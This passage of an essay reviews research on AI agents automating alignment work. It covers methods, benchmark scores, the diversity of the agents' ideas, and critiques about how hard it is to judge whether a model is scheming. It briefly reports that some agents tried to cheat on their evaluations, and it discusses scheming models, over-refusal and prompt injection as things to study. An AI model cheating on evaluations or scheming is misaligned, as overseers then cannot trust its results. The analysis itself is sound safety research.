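
The fitness score needs no labels either. For each pair of replies it is

(1 − |*p*₁ − (1 − *p*₂)|) × |2*p*₁ − 1|

where *p*₁ is the student's probability that the first reply is better, and *p*₂ is the same probability after the two replies swap places. A student with *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.2 has nearly reversed its verdict, as it should, and scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A student that favours whichever reply comes first, with 0.9 both times, scores only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

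Every part of this method is a known technique. Probes come from interpretability, reweighting from work on unreliable labels, and evolution strategies from optimisation without the usual gradients. The probe and the fitness score both use the principle that swapping the replies should reverse the verdict, and this principle connects the techniques. The combination might well be atypical, but the researchers didn't check how often earlier papers had paired these techniques.

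They described another method, Overlap Density, as "alien". It had a PGR of 0.75 and works by discarding half of the training examples. To choose which to keep, it turns each example into a point in the student's internal space and adds up four scores:

- whether a simple classifier can predict the teacher's label from the point's position
- whether neighbouring points have the same label
- whether the point lies in a crowded region
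- whether the teacher was moderately confident, ideally about 89% sure.

The student then trains on the teacher's labels for the remaining examples. The parts are again standard, including logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour count, but the combination is strange. It isn't obvious why these four scores belong together, or why a teacher that is 89% sure should be more useful than one that is 99% sure. One possible reason, given in the method's own notes, is that very confident labels may reflect a shortcut. "Alien" here seems to mean that a person would be unlikely to think of the method, since the researchers say they could still understand all the agents' ideas, and in far less time than it would have taken to come up with them.

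Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method, which had a PGR of 0.78, estimates how unreliable the teacher is on each kind of example and uses the student's predictions to correct the labels. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The student's initial predictions on the production data were too weak to correct much, perhaps because the researchers elicited them only as a single letter, A or B. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, but the technical report lists methods with higher scores, so the researchers may never have tested the best one on the production system.

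### Thirty human ideas against the agents' best

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covers problems closer to everyday safety work. It addresses ten ways models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful help). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The methods were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any that significantly reduced the small model's general ability.

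The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40%, and a method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero. This rewards methods that fix the behaviour in general over those that fit one test.

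The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

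The paper acknowledges that the human researchers and the agents worked under unequal conditions. The researchers wrote a proposal and never saw a result, while the agents revised theirs for up to two days. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. One round of feedback might have fixed this.

The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, compared with one to seven human ideas per failure. Even if both groups' scores followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of six only 1.3. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, averaged over the best method from each of several runs, while the human ideas closed 20%, averaged over all of them. The agents' best method for deception was only about 20% better than the best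 human idea.

That human idea and the agents' winning method were also similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives to a neutral question, using its own honest answers as the target. The human idea concentrated on questions where pressure had changed the model's answer. The agents' version added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to affirm the first and correct the second, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything. Both methods are clever refinements of a published approach.

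In both experiments some agents tried to cheat, so the researchers had to look for this and exclude the results.

### Starting from human ideas made no difference

If agents are good at refining ideas but poor at having them, they should do better when they start from a human idea. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this by comparing 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they chose their own. The two groups performed about equally well. Human ideas may still have helped both groups, because all the agents had read a survey of the published literature. The agents given a human idea could also abandon it after a fair try.

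A further test on jailbreaks compared three kinds of team, with seven runs of each. The first kind had no human ideas, the second had one that all five agents shared, and the third had five different ones. Different ideas made the search more varied at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits out of a possible 3, compared with 1.5 for a shared idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, and nearly every proposal belonged to the same family. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but within the margin of error.

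This seems to contradict the April result that different starting points help. The August test is stronger evidence because it repeated each condition, but it also used a newer model, a different problem and specific ideas instead of vague directions. Across the ten main runs, diversity stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while scores rose. Early variety may still matter, since the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run.

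### What kinds of method the agents proposed

The agents proposed 1,601 methods in the main runs. For each type of failure, they mostly chose the same approach, usually the dominant one in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Overall, 56% of the methods used ordinary training on examples and 28% used preference optimisation. Only two methods used reinforcement learning, probably because it takes more than half an hour.

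The agents could change methods in response to their scores. On jailbreaks and on a failure to admit uncertainty, they switched from training on examples to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it performed better. The typical proposal combined a conventional main technique with familiar additions. For example, 63% of the methods added something to preserve the model's general abilities, and 24% edited its internal activity to strengthen or weaken a behaviour.

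Three Claude models rated how surprising each idea would be to a researcher who knew the literature. They used a scale from 1 to 100, on which 21 to 40 means an obvious combination and 41 to 60 a non-obvious adaptation. The human ideas averaged 42, a random sample of the agents' ideas averaged 33, and the agents' winning methods averaged 36. Automated judges are often wrong about novelty, so the exact scores mean little, but the ranking is consistent with how heavily the agents relied on standard methods.

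The researchers then changed the rules for two failures, allowing an agent to train a method only if a judge rated its surprise above 60. The results bear directly on the claim that models favour conventional combinations:

| | Sycophancy, normal rules | Sycophancy, novelty required | Power seeking, normal rules | Power seeking, novelty required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise of the best method | 39 | 64 | 42 | 66 |
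| Share of safety gap closed | 23% | 34% | 41% | 41% |

The agents could produce more surprising methods when they had to, and these scored at least as well. In a separate test, an AI auditor talked with the trained models and tried to provoke the bad behaviour. The surprising method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model. Each condition was run only once, so the results show only that a more surprising method doesn't have to perform worse. They also suggest that the agents were capable of more than the conventional methods they proposed by default.

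### Whether recombination and a score are enough

Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue that automated research is already practical on problems whose outcomes can be graded, and that the bottleneck is moving from proposing ideas to designing good evaluations. Critics often say that models lack research taste, the sense of which ideas will work. Anthropic replies that a large volume of cheap experiments might make up for this. If so, many reasonable proposals and a reliable way to pick the best may be enough for alignment research, even if none of the proposals is brilliant.

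The August experiment offers some support. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The winning data consisted of about 2,400 ordinary examples made from simple templates and public datasets. However, Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced these figures, which gave it an advantage over Anthropic's normal training.

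The same paper shows how much the results depend on the score that agents are given to improve. In one run, agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. They had only one benchmark to improve, and their best method closed 71% of the gap on it. The method closed only 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on another. In another run, on a model with 32 billion parameters, the top method scored more than twice as high as the best acceptable one, but it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and built in a check for it. Someone therefore has to know what a good result would look like before the search begins, and people supplied that knowledge in both experiments.

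The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them:

- In "number go up" research, success means improving a clear metric. Both of Anthropic's experiments fit here.
- Normal science relies on experiments that people have to interpret, as in biology. Researchers ask whether an experiment was informative and what to try next, and they usually come to agree.
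- Conceptual research has neither experiments nor proofs to settle it, so people can only think and argue. Carlsmith's examples outside alignment are philosophy and futurism.

Some important alignment work is conceptual, including identifying new threats, clarifying what agency is, and building an overall case that a system is safe. Early proposals for supervising superhuman AI were also conceptual, when models were not yet good enough to test them on. Carlsmith considers this work the hardest to automate safely, because people have a poor record of judging it and disagree about it for decades.

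But he is fairly hopeful about the sequence. He thinks that building an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers probably won't require major conceptual advances. Automated empirical work could then test ways of evaluating conceptual work, for instance by having AIs debate a claim in front of a judge. This plan needs agents that are good at normal science, and neither of Anthropic's experiments tested whether they are.

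Other sceptics doubt that models can produce new concepts at all. In early 2025, Cole Wyeth wrote on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Abram Demski passed on one possible counterexample and asked readers to confirm it or offer others. None of the examples settled the matter:

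- A chemist reportedly fixed a failing synthesis with a model's suggestion and could find the idea nowhere online. Demski had heard this only as a rumour.
- Google's AI co-scientist proposed five hypotheses, one of which a laboratory had already confirmed but not published. Critics replied that the team had published a related finding and had given it to the system.
- Google DeepMind's FunSearch found a new mathematical construction after a model wrote millions of programs. A sceptic replied that the model was only one component of a larger search.
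- A model suggested a conjecture to three mathematicians and found a more elegant proof than theirs. Wyeth replied that the humans had proved it first.

One participant argued that sceptics were wrong to credit only the person when a model suggests ideas and a person rejects most of them. People also have insights by thinking up several half-formed ideas and rejecting most of them, the participant said, so the insight belongs to both the model and the person. On this view, sceptics who credit only the person will be surprised when models learn to reject the weak ideas too.

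Wyeth's test was to prove any open mathematical conjecture that nobody had constructed for the purpose, and models passed it in 2026. But his underlying standard was the production of conceptual knowledge, and that year's mathematical discoveries mostly used existing concepts. Anthropic's experiments don't settle whether models can meet that standard, because the agents could get high scores without any new concept.

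### Work that nobody can grade

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the hardest parts of alignment research are tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Their main example is estimating the probability that a new model is scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal. Nobody can measure this probability directly, so researchers use substitutes such as honesty tests and then have to judge how much they can infer from the results.

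Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite this argument as a reason for choosing problems with benchmarks, where researchers can judge a fix by an objective score. That is a fair defence of their experiment, but the difficulty remains, because deciding whether the benchmarks capture real deception is one of these judgments.

Scientists have usually corrected bad judgments through further experiments. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, but experiments and then relativity theory led physicists to abandon the idea. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, points out that alignment may lack tasks where researchers can safely try something, see what happens and adjust. An AI company that releases a chatbot that is bad at coding can improve the next one, but it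 may not get a second attempt if it wrongly concludes that a very powerful system is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to catch than human errors. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a scheming test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. These arguments are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure whether reviewers miss more errors in AI work than in human work.

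### Shared blind spots

When many agents think alike, they may all miss a good idea. They may also make the same mistake, and their agreement will then look like confirmation.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. To put numbers on this, suppose the chance of scheming was 20% beforehand. Suppose also that each paper was certain to be favourable if the model wasn't scheming, and had a 10% chance of being favourable if it was. If the errors are independent, ten favourable papers reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 40 billion.

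Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave. The theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, every paper will clear the model even if it is scheming. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 1 in 80, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly change it. Each of the ten papers could be careful and correctly reasoned, and a reviewer who read them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

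Human researchers also share assumptions, as the history of the aether shows, but copies of one model share parameters and training data too. The August experiment shows how far these copies can converge even from different starting points. Adding models from other companies may help less than hoped, because different models can also give similar answers.

Idea diversity can be valuable even where it doesn't raise scores. Agents that need only a high benchmark score lose little by settling on one family of methods. But if that family has a flaw the benchmark can't detect, every leading method will probably have it. A laboratory that wants independent evidence of safety would have to require different approaches throughout the search, as the novelty rule did, because the effect of different starting points wore off within about 20 methods.

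It would also have to know which approaches are independent, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that links between them can be hidden. Reading only a few key papers makes the evidence easier to combine, but if an agent picks the papers, the assessment depends on that agent's judgment. The researchers suggest a test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Running the test once with reviewers based on the same model as the author and once with reviewers based on a different model would show how much a shared model adds to the risk.
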